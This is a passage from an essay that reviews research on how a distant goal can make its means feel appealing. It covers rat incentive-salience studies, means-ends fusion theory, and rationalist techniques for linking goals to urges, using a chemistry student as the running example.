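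This contradicts Wise's claim that yesterday's rewards produce today's cravings, because yesterday the salt had been a punishment. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* accounts for results of this kind by adding the animal's bodily state to the temporal-difference calculation. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the pull of a cue is

W(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

where r is the reward value the animal has learned for the cue and κ (kappa) represents its present state. When the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2 and nothing follows. If a lack of salt raises κ to 100, log κ is about 4.6 and W becomes 2.6, so a cue that repelled the rat now attracts it. But a κ that applied to everything would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, which did not happen. Dayan and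 Berridge conclude that the rats must have learned which taste each lever predicted, as well as how good or bad it had been. In their terms, the rats were using a simple model.

*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a forum post, points out that the two lines of research seem to conflict, because Balleine's rats needed experience in the new state and the salt rats didn't. *Motivational control of goal directed action* had already suggested two processes. In the first, signals of an outcome affect behaviour according to whether the outcome is relevant to the animal's present need, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. In the second, actions depend on the value the animal has assigned to the outcome, which it has to learn. The lever in the salt experiment was a signal, while Balleine's rats had to press theirs to get food.

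The claim that all pull comes from rewarded experience is too strong. The salt rats did have to learn that the lever led to saltiness, but once they needed salt, the need was enough to make the lever attractive. Of the animal results, this one best supports the idea that an end can lend its appeal to whatever leads to it. But the experiment was small, the need was a physical emergency that the researchers created overnight, and the taste followed directly after the lever. It is unknown whether wanting to be a doctor can make a chemistry book attractive in the same way.

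### "Wanting", "liking" and the rats that bite the lever

Robinson and Berridge describe the salt lever as having become "wanted". *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* puts "wanting" in quotation marks to mean incentive salience, the motivational pull that a reward or a cue for it can have, whatever the person consciously plans or judges best. "Liking" is the pleasure of receiving the reward. Researchers infer it in rats from facial reactions: tongue movements and paw licking for pleasant tastes, gaping for nasty ones. The two depend on different brain systems, and dopamine is important to "wanting" but not to "liking", which fits the behaviour of the dopamine-depleted rats described earlier.

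Individual rats differ in how much "wanting" a cue triggers. In a common experiment, a lever comes out of the wall and then food drops into a dish some distance away, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff or bite it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish when the lever appears and wait. Both kinds have learned that the lever predicts food.

In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the two groups over six training sessions. According to *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, sign-trackers released more and more dopamine in response to the lever and less in response to the food. Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern if dopamine represents the prediction error, because the surprise moves from the reward to its earliest signal. Goal-trackers also learned that the lever predicted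 food, but their dopamine responses to both stayed about the same throughout. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* adds that rats need dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, to learn and perform sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* argues from this evidence that dopamine makes a cue attractive and does not simply track how well the cue predicts food.

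That division may be too simple. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired the learning of goal-tracking as well as sign-tracking. Goal-trackers may also be able to find a cue attractive. Robinson and Berridge had sorted three quarters of their rats into sign-trackers and goal-trackers beforehand, and both kinds went to the salt lever once they lacked salt. But with about nine sorted rats, the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Robinson and Berridge also note that the solution went straight into the rats' mouths, so there was no dish for goal-trackers to go to.

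Goal-trackers give the clearest evidence that an animal can know one thing leads to another without being drawn to the first. But the lever in these experiments only signals food, and biting it does not produce any. Sign-tracking therefore shows that appeal can move from a reward to something associated with it, even when pursuing that thing doesn't help to get the reward. Similarly, a student who wants to be a doctor might be strongly drawn to white coats, stethoscopes and hospital dramas but have no urge to read about reaction rates.

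### From levers to chemistry books

Cues can also strengthen useful actions. De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. People pressed the popcorn key more when they saw a picture previously associated with popcorn, although the picture had played no part in their learning to press it. This effect, called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, is a modest version of what someone hoping for a felt link would want, since a reminder of the end increases work on the means. However, the picture had the same effect after people had lost their appetite for popcorn. The extra effort did not depend on how much they wanted the end at that moment, whereas with a felt link it presumably should.

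Rats are also a poor guide to people because people can be told things. The Cambridge students stopped pressing the pedal once they heard that one wrist was safe. In another of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, 43 people learned to earn coins marked with abstract symbols. When they were told that a stock-market crash had made some of the coins worthless, they mostly stopped responding for those. Information can therefore change human behaviour at once, before people experience the change themselves, at least when the task takes a second and the consequence is immediate. None of the experiments described here tested whether information alone can keep someone at a hard task for an end several years away, which is what the student needs.

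A felt link between a means and its end is an experience in which the means seems appealing partly because of where it leads. Researchers can count how often a rat bites a lever, but they can't tell from the count whether the rat experiences the lever as having anything to do with food. Dayan and Berridge do point out that animals don't mistake a cue for its reward. When the arrival of another rat signals food, a hungry rat is drawn to the newcomer but still treats it as a rat, approaching and grooming it without trying to eat it.

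### Motivation as a product of simpler processes

Reward learning may also change what counts as an explanation of motivation. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object to psychologists explaining behaviour by naming a motive for it. For example, one popular account says that people explore and practise because they have a need for competence. They argue that such a motive is a black box, because it predicts behaviour without showing how the behaviour is produced. They think researchers should look for the underlying mental computations, and that "motivation" is a label people give to regular patterns in the resulting behaviour and experience.

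Murayama and Jach give the example of a model in which information is itself a reward. A person notices a gap in her knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding it feels good, which raises the value of similar information. It also reveals new gaps, so the process can sustain itself for years. Someone who worked this way would seem to have a need for competence, although the model contains no such need. Murayama and Jach offer reward learning only as an illustration and say that other models might do better.

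A critic could object that the model still relies on motivation under another name, since it assumes that people seek rewarding information. Murayama and Jach accept this, but answer that the assumed motive is narrower than the one it replaces, and that researchers can still ask what makes information rewarding, such as its novelty or how much uncertainty it removes. They also accept that questionnaires about motives predict achievement and well-being, but deny that this shows the motives are causes. Another worry is that a theorist who can call anything a reward can fit the model to any behaviour, as with Steel's definition of utility. Researchers can avoid this only by specifying in advance which information will be rewarding, a question Murayama and Jach leave open.

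In their view, saying that the student lacks motivation for chemistry describes the fact that she hasn't opened the book but doesn't explain it. Under the information model, one possible reason is that she doesn't yet know enough to notice a gap in her knowledge that she would enjoy filling. By the third page she may have several questions, and each answer could lead to another question. Curiosity would then make her want to keep reading, and it would motivate a reader with no wish to be a doctor just as well.

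## Means-ends fusion and the transfer of appeal

Curiosity might get the student through the chapter, but it wouldn't come from her wish to be a doctor. A theory from social psychology describes how that wish could itself make the reading attractive. *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) defines intrinsic motivation as means-ends fusion, the perception of an activity and its goal as one thing. The stronger the fusion, the more a person does the activity for its own sake.

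*The structure of intrinsic motivation*, a later review by Fishbach and Woolley, gives the example of a stroll in the park. If you ask someone why she is taking one, she can say little except that she wants a stroll. If she is crossing the park to get to work, the same walk is a means, and she watches her pace so that she arrives on time and not too sweaty. An activity that looks like it is clearly a means can also become fused with its goal. A gambler wants money, which people usually regard as an extrinsic reward, but he finds pulling the lever exciting because he doesn't separate it from winning.

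Most activities fall somewhere between these extremes. An employee may take a report home because it absorbs her and still work partly for a salary she thinks of as separate from it. According to Fishbach and Woolley, fusion is complete when someone achieves a goal, because what she is doing then has no further purpose. So chemistry could become more attractive to the student as she connects it more closely with medicine, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to become as attractive as medicine while she still experiences the two as separate.

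### Four causes of fusion

According to the theory, four conditions strengthen the connection between an activity and its goal: the two have occurred together many times, the link between them is unique, they resemble each other, and the goal is achieved during the activity or soon after it. The link is unique when the activity serves only this goal and no other activity achieves it.

In *Three sources of motivation*, Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2017) illustrate all four with a volunteer who cooks at a soup kitchen because she wants to feed homeless people. Whenever she cooks, they eat. Cooking and serving food is much like feeding someone, the meal comes soon afterwards, and in the short run only food will feed them. She can therefore feel that she is feeding people while she is still cooking.

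Tonight's reading meets almost none of these conditions. The student has no experience of reading a chapter and then becoming a doctor, and the career is years away. Medical schools also require biology and physics, and chemistry would be just as useful to a future pharmacist. Balancing equations looks nothing like examining a patient.

Delay and repetition already appear in discounting formulas and in temporal-difference learning. Uniqueness and resemblance are new, and they lead to a prediction that doesn't follow from those theories. Suppose medical schools require both anatomy and organic chemistry, and a student finds them equally hard and takes them in the same term. Anatomy should still appeal to her more, because it resembles medicine more closely. If it does, and she has no other reason to prefer it, then payoff, doubt, delay and effort can't explain the difference.

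The evidence for the four causes is uneven. For repetition, Fishbach and Woolley cite pigeons that become excited while pecking for food, and suggest that the birds value pecking as an end in itself. The excitement doesn't show this, because a pigeon could be excited about food without experiencing pecking and food as one thing. For resemblance, they mention a study in which people were motivated to rate songs for a reward of CDs and films for a reward of DVDs. They also argue that people will find it easier to connect a training course with improving than with relaxing. If an employer advertises the course as relaxing, the learning will seem to get in the way of relaxing.

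### Feelings that pass from a goal to its means

Fusion should make a person engage more with the activity, partly because the activity seems more useful for reaching the goal. She should also feel towards the activity some of what she feels towards the goal. Fishbach and Woolley cite a 2004 study by Fishbach, James Shah and Arie Kruglanski in support of this transfer of feeling.

The feeling that transfers depends on the goal. An employee who wants to excel may feel excited as she learns a new task, while one who wants to get through a review without criticism may feel relieved. If the student mainly wants to avoid disappointing her mother, a strong connection between chemistry and medicine would give her relief as she studies, but probably not much enthusiasm.

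Feelings might also pass from a means to its goal, and then to other means. *Means-to-goals affective transference*, a thesis, tested whether a pleasant way of pursuing a goal would make people more willing to pursue it in another way. People who had written a positive email to a loved one were less likely to give that person a gift rather than keep it. The thesis explains that different means to the same goal can inhibit each other. By the same reasoning, a student who spent the afternoon volunteering at a hospital might feel closer to medicine but less inclined to study chemistry.

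### Earlier rewards

The best experimental support for the theory concerns timing. In *It's about time* (2018), Woolley and Fishbach changed when people received a reward or thought they would receive it. In one experiment, some people considered the benefits they would get while watching the news on a late-night show, such as learning something new, and others considered the benefits they would get later, such as having something to discuss. Those who considered the immediate benefits were more intrinsically motivated to watch.

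Other participants read an excerpt from a book for pay. Those who expected an immediate bonus enjoyed the excerpt more, and found it more interesting, than those who expected the bonus in a month. They were also more likely to keep reading when they had free time.

Discounting explains why someone would work harder for money today than for the same money next month, but it doesn't so easily explain why earlier payment would make a book more interesting. Another possibility is that the prospect of quick payment put people in a good mood, which they mistook for interest in the book. Supporters of fusion could accept much of this, since they also think people fail to separate the pleasure of a reward from the activity that earns it. But a good mood should make whatever people do next more interesting, while fusion should affect only the activity they were paid for, so an experiment could test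 between the two explanations by adding an unpaid task.

Woolley and Fishbach also tried immediate rewards in a high-school mathematics class. They provided snacks and coloured pens, and the teacher played popular music during an assignment. The students worked longer and attempted more problems than students in an ordinary class. In another experiment, they directed people's attention to a benefit that was already there. Participants chose between two identical bags of baby carrots and ate from the one they chose. Those told to choose the tastier-looking bag ate almost 50 per cent more than those told to choose the healthier-looking one. The same approach failed with plain spinach leaves, which most people didn't find tasty. If the student doesn't already enjoy chemistry, telling her to focus on the enjoyment is unlikely to help.

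Snacks might help the student, but they have nothing to do with medicine. Fishbach and Woolley acknowledge that an immediate reward can change what an activity means to someone, who then thinks less about its long-term result and more about what they get while doing it. The student would then be attracted to studying chemistry with snacks, but her wish to be a doctor would not have made the chemistry more appealing. These experiments therefore show that a means can gain appeal from an immediate reward, but not that it can gain appeal from a distant end.

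### Enjoyment and persistence

The 2025 study of New Year's resolutions described earlier belongs to the same research programme. Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach regard enjoyment as a sign that someone experiences pursuing a goal as an end in itself. Because the year-long survey relied on people's own reports of success, they also sought a more objective measure, asking 439 American adults who wanted to walk more to copy their daily step counts for the past fortnight from their phones. Participants averaged about 6,500 steps a day. Those whose enjoyment of walking was one standard deviation above average walked about 1,250 steps more, while how important they considered walking made no significant difference.

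The participants rated their enjoyment after the fortnight, so walking a lot may have made them like it. The year-long survey gives some evidence against this. People who had kept to a resolution by one survey did not enjoy it significantly more at the next. When the researchers controlled for how easy a resolution was and how long people had expected to pursue it, enjoyment still predicted whether they completed it.

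Among the 267 people who finished the Chinese study, enjoyment had a coefficient of 0.31 and importance had one of 0.05. Answers to the three importance questions agreed only weakly with one another, which made the importance score a poor measure and less likely to predict anything.

Importance has a clearer role when people choose their goals. In a follow-up, 90 per cent of participants said that if they made a resolution, they would do so because it mattered in the long run, not because it was enjoyable. Across twenty common resolutions, importance predicted which ones people would set much more strongly than enjoyment did (2.76 against 0.50). So the student's belief that chemistry matters may explain why she enrolled in the course but do little to get her to read on a particular evening.

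It is less clear that enjoyment gets people started. In the experiment with the product-scanning app, describing the app as a game increased how much people scanned but had no significant effect on whether they scanned anything. About 95 per cent scanned at least one product, which left little room for a difference. Participants had also already agreed to download the app and use it for a day, so they were past the point where the student is stuck.

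The resolution studies support fusion theory only indirectly. The researchers asked how enjoyable, engaging and positive an activity was, but not whether people experienced it as one with its goal. Someone may enjoy running because she likes the music she listens to on her runs, without thinking about her health. Any theory in which people tend to keep doing what they enjoy would predict the same results.

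### When another purpose lowers the appeal

If a unique link strengthens fusion, giving an activity more purposes should weaken it. Psychologists call this dilution. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach describe a 2007 experiment by Ying Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski in which some people learned that a pen was also a laser pointer. Those people were less likely to choose it for writing than people who knew it only as a pen, although the extra function didn't make it write worse. On this account, each additional goal weakens the mental connection between the means and every other goal, so the means seems less effective for all of them.

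Michal Maimaran and Fishbach found something similar with food in 2014. Children aged three to five ate fewer carrots or crackers when the researchers told them the food had a benefit beyond taste, such as helping them read or count. In a 2019 study of college cafeterias, students ate almost 30 per cent less of a turnip dish when its label called it a healthy choice than when it mentioned herbs, honey and a balsamic glaze. The turnip result is weaker evidence, because the second label also makes the dish sound better cooked.

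The children may have concluded that if an adult has to give reasons for eating a carrot, it probably doesn't taste very good. Adults seem to reason this way about money. When Woolley and Fishbach told online workers that their next task would pay more, the workers expected to enjoy it less. But while doing the task, workers with the bonus enjoyed it more than those without it. Telling people that an activity is useful may therefore put them off starting it, even when it doesn't make the activity less enjoyable.

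Psychologists have argued for half a century about how rewards affect interest. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) traces the research to three experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971. It describes them as far from definitive but important in starting the study of motivation that comes from within. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied children who already liked drawing, and offered some of them a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon. These children kept drawing while they could earn the award, but drew much less than before once it was no longer offered. The usual explanation, called over-justification, is that the children already had a good enough reason to draw, and the award replaced it with another that then disappeared.

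Fishbach and Woolley interpret the result as dilution, in which the award weakened the connection between drawing and self-expression. They support this with a 1995 experiment in which E. Tory Higgins and colleagues gave children a booklet that combined reading with colouring. When the researchers removed either activity, the children were less interested in the one that remained. Neither activity was a prize for the other, so the loss of interest can't be due only to external rewards. Fishbach and Woolley also cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan as evidence that paying people for something they didn't expect to be paid for can reduce their interest in it.

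Other studies of a second purpose give mixed results:

- Cadets at West Point, the American military academy, who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than those who wanted only to develop themselves.
- Paid firefighters who enjoyed the work and also wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Paid fundraisers with both motives made more calls and raised more money.
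- In a 2017 study, people relaxed their efforts when a bonus was introduced, but soon returned to work.
- In the year-long resolutions survey, people who thought their resolution more important did not enjoy it less later on.

Fishbach and Woolley reconcile these results by proposing that an extra reason to act reduces motivation when people already have enough reason and don't expect another, but increases it when they have too little. Employees expect to be paid, so pay seldom reduces their interest, whereas a small payment for something described as a favour can. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit either a rise or a fall in motivation unless researchers establish beforehand whether people had enough reason to act.

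Unlike the children who liked drawing, the student has little interest in chemistry for a reward to undermine. Her case may be closer to the pen example. Her teachers might tell her that chemistry will train her mind, raise her average and keep pharmacy open as a career. These reasons could all be true, but together they might make chemistry seem less like the way into medicine.

### Measuring the link in bits

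David Melnikoff and colleagues tried to replace the vague term "fusion" with a quantity. They were studying flow, the state of being immersed in what one is doing. Fishbach and Woolley count the Melnikoff team's work as evidence for a structural view of intrinsic motivation.

The quantity is mutual information, which measures how much learning the value of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let M be the result of a step (the means) and E the result the person is after (the end). Then

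I(M; E) = Σ P(m, e) × log₂ [P(e | m) / P(e)]

where the sum runs over every combination of a result m of the step and a result e for the end. The answer is in bits.

Suppose a step succeeds half the time. If success always brings the end and failure never does, the person begins with a fifty-fifty uncertainty, and the result of the step removes all of it. That is 1 bit. If success brings the end 80 per cent of the time and failure brings it 20 per cent of the time, she is still somewhat uncertain after seeing the result. The remaining uncertainty is

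−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

so the link is worth only about 0.28 bits. If the end is equally likely whether the step succeeds or fails, the link is worth nothing.

Melnikoff and colleagues tested this with a computer game in which players tried to press the space bar before a tile vanished from the screen. A successful press changed the tile's colour and usually made a ten-cent bonus more likely. The researchers secretly controlled how often players succeeded by showing the tile for either 0.75 seconds or 0.25 seconds, and almost no one can respond within 0.25 seconds. In two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, players found the game more immersive and engaging when the link carried more information. A version's average payout was unrelated to how much information its link carried.

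In a third experiment, with 236 people, players succeeded half the time and earned ten cents for each success. In one version a miss cost nothing, so each result carried 1 bit of information. In another, a miss was equally likely to cost nothing or two cents, which raised the information to 1.5 bits. Players found this version more absorbing, by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale, although it paid them slightly less. They didn't enjoy it significantly more. In a fourth experiment, the amount of information made no difference to how absorbed people felt when they only watched the game.

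These results separate fusion from the transfer of appeal. On this theory, flow depends on how closely the means is tied to the end, not on how valuable the end is. A game played for ten cents could absorb the student more than a chapter she reads for her career. If so, the immersion isn't appeal transferred from the end.

The man with the car keys shows that immersion isn't necessary for action either. He always succeeds in putting his keys in his pocket, so doing it gives him no information (0 bits) about whether he will get his chocolate, but he still picks them up.

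Suppose the student has an even chance of understanding tonight's chapter, and that understanding it raises her chance of becoming a doctor from 49 to 51 per cent. The link between the reading and the career then measures about 0.0003 bits. But if her aim tonight is to find out why some reactions give off heat, and understanding the chapter will settle the question, the link is a full bit. The measure depends on what she takes her means and end to be. *Optimal Task Representations for Engagement, Enjoyment, and Performance* reports three experiments in which the way people represented a task affected flow as the theory predicted. The student might therefore become more absorbed if she treated the reading as a way to answer a question, though her absorption would again have little to do with becoming a doctor.

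### Whether the content of the goal matters

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory gives the content of goals a larger role. It holds that people are born needing autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others), and learn to want money, power and status. Activities that satisfy the innate needs are more likely to be intrinsically motivating.

Fishbach and Woolley argue that particular goal content is neither necessary nor sufficient for intrinsic motivation. An employee who takes a long, difficult training course to get a promotion is pursuing growth, but experiences the course as a means. The gambler is pursuing money but is absorbed in the game. The first example is a weak objection to Ryan and Deci, who would also call the employee's motivation extrinsic because she is taking the course for a separate outcome. It counts mainly against textbooks that equate intrinsic motivation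 with pursuing certain goals. Fishbach and Woolley also accept that innate needs and intrinsic motivation tend to go together, which self-determination theory can explain but the structural theory has to assume.

The two theories' predictions would differ more if a tutor paid the student in cash after every problem she solved. The structural theory predicts that quick payment would make chemistry more enjoyable for her if she regarded it as paid work. Self-determination theory predicts that she would enjoy it less if the money made her feel controlled. The experiments with the book excerpt favour the structural prediction, but only for people who had signed up to be paid.

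Another of Fishbach and Woolley's examples is a problem for their theory. They suggest that opioid addiction develops when a patient can no longer separate the medicine from feeling well, so that the two become fused. Yet Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge found that people with addictions can have strong urges for a drug they no longer expect to like much. Such a person would be highly engaged without enjoying the activity, but the theory attributes both engagement and enjoyment to fusion.

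*Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, 2019) criticises the usual distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation on different grounds. It describes a long tradition in the social sciences of treating the relation between means and ends as essentially arbitrary, and proposes excellence as a goal. For the student, this suggests a difference between wanting to be a doctor and wanting to be a good one. If she only wants the job, chemistry is just a requirement that medical schools could have replaced with Latin, whereas if she wants to be good at it, understanding how drugs act in the body is part of what she wants. The resemblance condition in means-ends fusion theory captures some of this, but a course can resemble medicine without making anyone a better doctor.

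### Whether fusion explains intrinsic motivation

Kruglanski and colleagues define intrinsic motivation as perceived fusion, whereas Fishbach and Woolley write that fusion causes it, and both can't be right. If fusion and intrinsic motivation are the same thing, saying that the student would enjoy chemistry more if she fused it with medicine only restates what has to happen. Murayama and Jach's objection to motives that work as black boxes would apply here too. Measurement makes the problem worse because researchers usually infer fusion from the interest and enjoyment it is supposed to explain.

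The four causes are more informative than the definition because an experimenter can bring a reward forward or add a second purpose without first asking people about enjoyment, then measure how their interest changes. Mutual information can also be calculated in advance, at least for simple games. It is still uncertain whether these changes all work through a single perception of unity. Paying someone sooner might improve her mood, and telling her that an activity is useful might make her suspicious, and neither effect would involve fusion.

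The word also covers two conditions that matter differently to the student. The person strolling in the park has no further goal, so the walk's appeal can't come from one. The soup-kitchen volunteer does have a further goal, and cooking appeals to her because it feeds people. A student who came to love chemistry could be in either position, and enjoyment ratings would be the same in both.

Researchers could test whether people enjoy a means for its own sake or because they feel it is linked to an end. They would need to see what happens when the end loses its appeal, as they do with rats by making food pellets unattractive. They could recruit pre-medical students who enjoy chemistry and compare their interest in it before and after some of them decide against medicine. If the enjoyment came from a felt link to medicine, it should fall once medicine no longer attracts them, whereas students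 who enjoy chemistry for its own sake should keep reading about it.

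## Connecting stated goals to felt urges

The student with the closed book doesn't enjoy chemistry, either for its own sake or as part of medicine, yet she is sincere when she says that she wants to be a doctor and that the exam matters. In 2012 Anna Salamon, who writes about rationality, suggested that people have two kinds of wanting and that the connection between them is unreliable, so someone can sincerely state a goal and still feel no urge to pursue it.

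### Goals and urges

Salamon uses "goals" to mean the things people tell themselves they are aiming at when they think and plan, and "urges" to mean immediate emotional pulls, such as wanting to drink the hot cocoa on the table. A goal may be an end, such as becoming a doctor, or a means, such as studying chemistry tonight, and a person can have either without an urge to pursue it.

Salamon gives the example of Joe, who studies long hours and is proud of being driven. While he studies, he often looks out of the window, doodles, or moves his eyes over the text while thinking about something else. Joe seems to have an urge to put in the hours but not to learn the material. Salamon thinks people sometimes feel rewarded for doing things only loosely associated with a goal, whether or not those things help. Joe might get the same feeling from buying highlighters.

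Salamon compares goals to the beliefs people profess, and urges to what they actually expect. Someone may say there are no ghosts and still be frightened in a haunted house. A commenter pointed out that this person does expect no ghosts, and would bet on it, so his fear is separate from both what he says and what he expects. The commenter suggested likewise splitting wanting into what people feel drawn to, what they like, and what they approve of wanting. That division fits the animal evidence better, because rats without dopamine can like a sweet taste but never go after it.

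People can't rely on urges alone. When Salamon gets into her car, she has an urge for it not to be broken, but an oil change is never what she most wants at that or any other moment, so she would never arrange one without planning. People can also adopt goals without acting on them. A woman who keeps borrowing from her friends may insist that she wants a job because saying so reassures them. Putting a task on a list can also ease the feeling that one ought to do it, so a student who writes "chemistry, 8 p.m." in her diary may feel better without being any closer to studying.

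Salamon thinks people can have a goal and still fail to act on it. People are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as for their parents, she says, but they do care about surviving, since they would run from a tiger and might fight one to protect their parents. They act on the tiger because it produces an urge, which a hospital's death rate doesn't. She gives no figures on how people choose hospitals, and her argument shows only that someone can care and do nothing, not that a particular person cares. Better evidence about the student would come from moments when her career does produce an urge. If a medical school emailed to say it would cancel her application unless she replied within the hour, and she ignored that too, her friends would have reason to doubt that she cared about becoming a doctor.

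### Status and willpower

In *The curse of identity*, Kaj Sotala (2011) offers a less flattering explanation and describes three of his own experiences. At university he wanted to prepare to work on what he considered humanity's most important problem. He attempted twice the recommended course load, taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed, and burned out. Later he became spokesman for the Finnish Pirate Party, although he was bad at live interviews and hated talking to strangers on the phone. He also helped Yudkowsky write a book, mostly by sitting next to him to keep him working, and was unhappy because anyone could have done the same.

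Sotala believes that in each case he had unknowingly replaced his goal with that of appearing to do prestigious work for a cause. He thinks many students do this. They say they study to improve their earnings, but they may only want to be the kind of person who studies hard, and looking busy is enough for that. Sotala quotes PJ Eby, who goes further and suggests that people can feel ambitious without doing any work, by suffering over their failure to do it. On this view, the student's hour at her desk gives her what she wants even without any studying, because she wants to feel like a struggling future doctor.

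One reader objected that Sotala's mistakes had brought him very little prestige, since graduating late and damaging one's own party aren't impressive. Sotala replied that the person's own idea of prestige is what matters. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because someone could consider almost anything prestigious.

Salamon wrote partly in response to Sotala. She accepts that people have an urge for status and often underestimate it, but she thinks his explanation is overused. Sotala gained little prestige by feeling guilty, and people who neglect to compare hospitals for their own care aren't trying to impress anyone. If people neglect private goals as often as public ones, a general weakness in connecting goals to urges explains more than status does. Finding that the student works better around other people wouldn't show which theory is right. Sotala would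 expect her to work better in a library because people can see her, and Salamon could expect the same because the approval of friends would give her an immediate reason to open the book.

A commenter on Salamon's essay thought she had exaggerated the gap. He argued that most people have never practised attaching urges to their goals, so their lives would be in chaos if goals had little power of their own. He suggested instead that willpower is limited and making decisions uses it up, so people save it for the goals where it will do the most good and neglect others. If so, the student should find it easier to start on a morning when she hasn't yet had to force herself to do anything. Psychologists dispute whether willpower runs down in this way. Even if it does, the theory explains only why she can't overcome her reluctance tonight. It doesn't explain why reading chemistry needs willpower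 when picking up car keys doesn't, which is the difference at issue.

### The parking ticket and the paycheck

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches techniques for reasoning and self-management. Its handbook chapter *Taste & Shaping*, which grew out of a class once called "Propagating Urges", offers an explanation of why instrumental goals often motivate less than terminal ones. It starts from the observation that objects and actions carry a quick overall feeling of attraction or aversion, which it calls a "yum" or a "yuck". The sound of a laptop hitting a concrete floor is painful to many people, as if the sound itself were bad. People also come to hate the sound of their alarm clock, though few chose an unpleasant one.

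In CFAR's account, a person has an implicit model of what helps and harms her goals, and the feeling reflects what this model predicts about the thing in front of her. The feeling then reinforces or discourages what she has just thought or done. CFAR thinks it has a large influence on behaviour, even if it is weak, because it comes immediately.

People can therefore train themselves in the wrong direction. One of CFAR's examples is a junior executive who calls himself stupid every time he notices a mistake. Because the insult comes right after the noticing, he learns to stop noticing. In another, a mother greets her grown child's phone call by complaining that he never calls, which makes him less inclined to call again. The student may be doing something similar if she opens the book, loses the thread and tells herself she will never pass, since this punishes her for opening the book.

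CFAR's main illustration compares two envelopes. One contains a $40 parking ticket, with a further penalty of $110 if the driver doesn't pay within sixty days. The other contains a $110 paycheck that expires in sixty days. Dealing with either one leaves a person $110 better off than ignoring it, but CFAR suggests that many people would react to them differently. Seeing the ticket hurts a little, so the driver puts it aside. A few days later she sees it again, feels another twinge, and moves it to a different pile. Weeks pass before she makes herself pay, and she feels bad even while doing it. With the paycheck, she feels a small thrill at each step towards cashing it, and she is happy to stop at the bank the next day.

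According to CFAR, the driver implicitly associates the ticket with losing money, so handling it feels like moving away from her goal of having money in the bank. She could correct this implicit model by thinking of herself as having already lost $150, and of the envelope as containing a $110 rebate. Paying the fine would then feel more like cashing a cheque.

The two envelopes are less alike than CFAR claims. A driver who pays on the fifty-ninth day pays $40, the same as on the first day, while someone who waits fifty-nine days to cash a paycheck goes without the money for two months. This difference alone gives a person reason to cash the paycheck at once and put off paying the fine, but it doesn't explain why she would hide the ticket from herself or risk missing the deadline. The example is a thought experiment, and CFAR doesn't report how long people actually leave either envelope. Researchers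 could make a fairer comparison by giving two groups the same bill with the same deadline, telling one group about a late fee and the other about a rebate for paying on time, and measuring how long each group takes to pay.

CFAR proposes that people do for every step toward a goal what the rebate does for the ticket, so that each step has "the same sort of feel or flavor as the end goal". A person would then want, in the moment, to do what will get her what she wants in the long run. This is the most ambitious form of the felt link. The student would feel the same way about tonight's chapter as about medicine.

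### Four techniques

Salamon and CFAR recommend several ways to bring this about. The simplest is to ask what good result an action will have. Salamon warns that the answer has to be a consequence, and that "I'll be a free-software supporter" is not a consequence of installing free software. By the same test, a student could answer "I'll be able to do the equilibrium problems in Friday's class" but not "Because I'm a pre-medical student."

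The second technique is to start each work session by naming one important thing to accomplish, then to picture it and its rewards until an urge to accomplish it appears. Joe only has an urge to log hours, and the technique is meant to give him an urge for something those hours could produce.

A third technique, which Salamon credits to CFAR instructor Andrew Critch, is to reward the desire to act. When a person notices a real desire to do something she would like to want to do, she immediately eats a sweet, or pumps her fist and says "Yes!" The student would do this as soon as she felt curious about a reaction, before reading anything. CFAR similarly advises someone who planned to spend four hours on a term paper but managed one to count that hour as progress, because berating himself will make the next attempt harder to face.

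The last is to find and correct the belief behind an aversion. CFAR treats a feeling of "yuck" as tentative evidence that part of the person expects the activity to harm one of her goals, possibly one she doesn't like to admit to. The student might find that the book threatens her picture of herself as clever. She could then ask whether getting lost on page two would show that she isn't clever.

Rewards can reinforce the wrong thing. CFAR describes a student who puts a jellybean at the end of every paragraph she has to read, and so learns to enjoy reaching the ends of paragraphs, whether or not she has understood them. While recovering from an injury, Critch once used immediate rewards in a way that trained him to like pain, and he had to reverse the process.

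CFAR acknowledges in the chapter that the framework as a whole has strong anecdotal support but no formal research behind it, though there is some academic support for the effects of priming and of retelling a situation as a different story. The anecdotes are mixed. One person who had rewarded himself for useful work for a few months said that he was studying more, but he doubted that the rewards were responsible and found that unpleasant consequences affected him much more. But researchers have run controlled tests of several exercises that resemble parts of the framework.

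### Writing about why a subject matters

The exercise most like asking "what good will this do?" is the utility-value intervention, in which students write about how their coursework is useful or relevant to them. *Promoting interest and performance in high school science classes* (Hulleman and Harackiewicz, 2009) reports a randomised experiment that tested it with American high-school students. Among students who did not expect to do well, those who connected the material to their own lives became more interested in science and got better grades.

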